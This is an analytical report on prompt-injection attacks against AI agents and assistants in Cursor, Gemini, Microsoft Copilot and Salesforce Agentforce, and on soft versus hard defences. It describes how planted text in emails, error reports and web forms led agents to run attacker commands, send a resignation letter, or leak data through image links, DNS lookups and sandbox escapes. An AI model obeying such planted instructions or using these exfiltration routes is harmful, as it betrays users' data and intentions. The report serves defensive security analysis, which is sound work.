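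The sandbox is stricter, but its default list of allowed sites includes googleapis.com, a domain under which Google's customers can rent storage. In principle, this leaves the same kind of gap that OpenAI's url_safe had with Azure Blob.

On 1 October 2026, fifteen months after Simakov's report, Cursor added a setting that requires approval before the agent reads files outside the project. The setting is off by default. Unless a user or employer turns it on or blocks access another way, the agent can still open the kind of credentials file that Simakov targeted.

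### Agentjacking and the reply from Sentry

In 2026 another security firm, Tenet, used a similar route but reported it to the company that supplied the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Programs send these reports to an address called a DSN, which websites often include in code that any visitor can read. An attacker can use that address to submit a fake error with a supposed fix. When a developer asks a coding agent to check unresolved errors, the agent reads the fake one and runs the command it contains.

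According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the technique worked with Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tenet identified 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs, and agents at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Tenet's findings are better evidence of real exposure than Zenity's count of mailboxes that open Jira tickets.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific string of text. An attacker could presumably avoid the filter by changing the string. Cursor had pointed to data sources as the danger, but even after Sentry, one such source, added its filter, users still had to decide for themselves what their agents could retrieve and run.

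### Gemini

Zenity's attacks on Gemini, which produced the phishing link and the false bank details, were the same ones Bargury had shown against Microsoft's Copilot a year earlier. The attacker ties the hidden instructions to a request the user is likely to make, such as summarising the inbox. When the user makes that request, Gemini answers as the attacker wants.

Bargury listed every Gemini user as vulnerable. Unlike the Einstein attack, the Gemini attack didn't require an administrator to have added an action. The Decoder noted that other researchers, from Israel, had gone further by using calendar invites to make Gemini control internet-connected devices.

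Bargury did not reprint any reply from Google about the closed ticket, but Google told SecurityWeek that it had "recently deployed new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue". It did not say when it deployed them. The demonstrations may well have worked when Zenity recorded them and stopped working before Google made its statement.

Google's claim was also much broader than Salesforce's. Salesforce said it had fixed one "specific issue", which someone could check by rerunning the original attack. Google said it had fixed a type of issue, and showing that Zenity's emails no longer worked would be only weak evidence of that. Testing Google's claim would require many new attacks, written by people who knew the defences and were trying to get round them.

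Google added that work on prompt injection was largely academic research into hypothetical attacks, and that the technique was rarely used in real ones. Zenity's demonstrations don't contradict this, but such attacks would be easy to miss. If Gemini gave an employee the wrong bank details and the employee paid, the company would probably treat it as ordinary invoice fraud and might never look for instructions hidden in an old email.

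## Is prompt injection a fixable bug or a design limitation?

Google said it had fixed prompt injection as a "type of issue". Engineers can stop a given attack if at least one step in its chain relies on a defect they can remove. But they may not be able to fix prompt injection as a whole if a language model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Both conditions can hold, because a vendor can block every known attack and still have a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

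SearchLeak, one of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaws from 2026, combined a prompt injection with two classic web flaws, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). One was a timing error that let the browser act on code in Copilot's answer before Copilot had neutralised it. The other let the attacker send a request through a server the browser already trusted. The attack needed all three parts, according to Computing's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat*, so repairing either web flaw would have stopped it without making the model any less vulnerable to prompt injection.

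Several attack chains can also use the same weakness. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) described three attacks on Copilot that he and his colleagues at Cato Networks had found. All three began with an email that the user never opened. When the user next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions inside. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) lists the three ways the attacks sent data out: an image address that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, a link inside a document that Copilot had written, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox that supposedly had no network access. Microsoft closed these routes on three different dates between September and November 2026. Its filter for injected instructions had stopped none of the attacks. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365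 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that Cato knew of no real-world attacks.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Software has had a similar problem before with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname and builds each query by pasting in whatever the customer types. An attacker types a quotation mark, which the database treats as the end of the surname, and then a condition that is true of every order. The database treats the condition as part of the query and returns everybody's orders.

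A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program first sends the query with a gap where the surname will go, and the database interprets it. The program then supplies the surname, which the database compares with its records as plain text. The attacker's quotation mark is treated as part of a name that matches no record. This works for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

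David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. A model receives one run of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next. A developer can put labels around an email to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too, and the model may or may not respect them. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

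This claim applies to current models and has not been proven. A future model might take instructions and data through separate inputs and keep them apart. But vendors now train models to favour one kind of text over another, which only makes an injection less likely to succeed.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can do when they do. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

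One simple rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not open confidential files. The rule would have stopped Sharbat's attack on the Copilot Studio agent, but it would also have stopped the agent from looking up customers' details when they wrote in, which was part of its job.

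Even SQL injection took a long time to go away. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, because websites came to depend on databases before most had dealt with the risk. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury had made a related argument in July 2025, in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace every route from a user's input to the database and check that each one includes a step that makes the input safe. Nobody can trace those routes through a language model. An observer may see that ChatGPT read a document and then searched the web, but not whether the document prompted the search or some of its contents went into the search terms.

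Vendors therefore rely heavily on soft boundaries. They train the model to resist injected instructions, give it rules in its system instructions, or pass documents through a classifier before the model reads them. Bargury accepts that these are useful, and gives the example of ChatGPT refusing to store a false memory that he had planted in a Google Drive document. Soft boundaries also work across products from many companies, whereas a hard boundary requires its designers to know the whole environment.

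He objects that they work only "most of the time", and attackers can keep trying. If each email independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches a text once will probably catch it again, but an attacker can vary the text.

His examples of hard boundaries were Einstein not reading its own search results, ChatGPT's url_safe check, and Copilot not displaying images from the web at the time. He suggested that Microsoft could have built another by having company documents searched by an agent that cannot start a web search, whatever instructions those documents contain. He wrote that only strict control over where data could flow had kept his team from zero-click exploits.

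He admits that such limits make agents less useful, and compares them to a surgeon removing a whole organ as a precaution. He also thinks market pressure is eliminating these limits. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed the links that Copilot generated, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental interface. All three restrictions were gone by July 2025. Copilot later gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, and ReLeak used all three, which supports his view. But vendors have also added some hard limits. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, and Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation by default before an agent sends email. Lockdown Mode is optional, which fits his point about usefulness.

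Zenity has a stake in this argument because it sells a product called Boundaries, which it advertises in *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*. But people outside the firm hold the same view of guardrails, the industry's usual term for soft boundaries. In *When Guardrails Arent Enough*, presented at the same Black Hat conference, Brauchler (2025) said that guardrails are statistical measures and that "every guardrail can and will be bypassed".

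### How hard boundaries failed

Attackers got past hard boundaries as well, in several of the products that Zenity and other firms tested.

| Hard boundary | How researchers got past it |
|---|---|
| Einstein did not read its search results | The results stayed in the conversation, and Einstein read them at the next question |
| ChatGPT checked image addresses | It trusted a domain where anyone could rent storage |
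| Salesforce limited images to approved domains | One approved domain had expired and was for sale |
| Salesforce blocked untrusted web addresses in agents' output | Zenity sent the data out through DNS lookups |
| Copilot ran code without network access | Cato's researchers got round the sandbox's restrictions |

The DNS case is Zenity's most recent finding on Salesforce. Computers use DNS, the internet's directory, to find the server behind a domain name. The request eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can read data placed in front of the domain name even if nobody opens the page. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity used this method to take company names and deal sizes from Agentforce, in an attack it called SalesBleed. Zenity reported the bypass to Salesforce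 in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

Bargury says that attackers get past hard boundaries through software bugs. That describes the last two rows of the table fairly well, but not the first three. In those, as far as outsiders can tell, the software worked as intended, but its designers had trusted a domain that strangers could use or forgotten that old search results were still in the model's context. Bargury puts some hope in proving software correct, but proving that a program follows its rules doesn't show that its designers chose the right ones.

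The distinction still helps in judging a repair. After Salesforce recovered its expired domain, attackers could not bring that leak back by rewording the malicious text.

### Tests of both kinds of defence

Most published evidence for soft boundaries used to come from testing them against fixed sets of attacks, which is a weak test because real attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to tailor attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

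That figure doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary malicious email will fool ChatGPT, because the researchers could make many attempts and commercial products stack several defences. But the study does show that a low success rate against old attacks is weak evidence of security. A vendor's statement that a reported text no longer works is even weaker evidence of the same kind.

For a hard boundary, David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes their system, CaMeL, which splits each task between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts what the program needs, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of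 rules before every tool call. Instructions in an email therefore can't add a step to the program.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with this guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, which seems a modest loss. However, CaMeL has to plan before it reads the text it is working on, so it doesn't suit tasks where the instructions are in that text. A developer who tells Cursor to deal with a Jira ticket, the task Simakov attacked, wants the agent to take its instructions from the ticket. The email can also still supply false facts. If a user asks for a supplier's bank details and the only source is a forged message, the agent will follow the right steps and still return the wrong account number, unless a rule about trusted sources blocks it.

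### OpenAI's case for continuous hardening

Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about the agent in its web browser. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and argued for finding attacks faster than outsiders do.

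OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the steps and reasoning the agent would have produced. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again, several times. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which should give OpenAI a head start. In one attack the model found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

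This is a better defense against adaptive attackers than a filter that learns one text at a time. It's hard to know how much better, because OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update. Even if many attacks have been discovered, a very large number could remain undiscovered.

The comparison with scams is fair in that people still use email although nobody expects fraud to end, but it fits less well on responsibility. A scam victim at least saw the message and made a decision, while an agent's user may have seen nothing. OpenAI nonetheless advises users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give narrow instructions. Narrow instructions would not have helped in OpenAI's own demonstration, where the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. A confirmation request might have helped, if the user read it.

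OpenAI and the NCSC differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's post focuses mostly on making the agent harder to fool, while the NCSC's David C would focus on limiting the damage. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on limiting damage, at least for businesses. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

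### EchoLeak, ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Microsoft has generally assigned CVEs to prompt injections that leak data. EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported in January 2025, let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Willison noted that the attack first had to get past Microsoft's injection classifier. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users didn't need to take any action, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft also assigned a CVE to Johann Rehberger's later Copilot findings, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

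The severity scores are less consistent than the CVEs. EchoLeak's usual score is 9.3 out of 10, but Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a 7.5. The 7.5 assumes no user interaction, although the user had to ask Copilot something before it would read the email. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 because the user had to click a link, while Varonis, the security firm that publicised it, called it critical. The scoring therefore counts a click as user interaction but not an ordinary question, which Bargury's definition of zero-click treats in much the same way.

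In late 2025, Capsule Security found matching flaws in products from Microsoft and Salesforce. In ShareLeak, the attacker typed instructions into a public form built with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. A Copilot Studio agent processed the form and emailed customer data to the attacker. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that PipeLeak did much the same to Salesforce's Agentforce through a sales enquiry form.

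Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on 15 January, according to Claw Times. The same article says the patch did not fully prevent leaks. Claw Times may have misread Capsule's finding that data got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour. A CSO Online report reposted on longform.social describes that finding as part of the original flaw.

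Salesforce initially called PipeLeak "configuration-specific", and Capsule objected. By mid-April 2026 Salesforce had not issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858.wasmer.app. It then said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email.

ShareLeak has a public record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), under the identifier CVE-2026-21520. It gives a severity score of 7.5, the affected product and the date. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Salesforce users had no such entry for PipeLeak, so they could not easily tell whether they had been exposed, which period of their logs to check, or how the flaw compared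 with others. A company choosing between the two products might conclude that Salesforce's had fewer flaws simply because Microsoft had published more of its own.

The record, though, has no version numbers, because Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's computers, and it doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Salesforce's short statement is more informative on that point, since a customer can check whether an agent asks before sending email. Microsoft also filed ShareLeak under command injection, which the record defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in a command. That definition suits SQL, where a quotation mark is a special element, but any ordinary sentence in a prompt can carry an attack, so there is no fixed set of characters to neutralise.

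The public record is even vaguer for injections that only influence an answer. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to bias what AI assistants recommend, so companies are already using this milder kind of manipulation. Microsoft said that in several cases it "could no longer" reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot, and that its protections keep changing. This describes a soft boundary honestly, but it gives customers no date after which they can consider themselves safe.

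The ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed attacks all used Salesforce's enquiry form. Each took data out by a different route, which Salesforce closed after the attack was reported. The form still has to accept text from strangers, because its purpose is to collect their enquiries.
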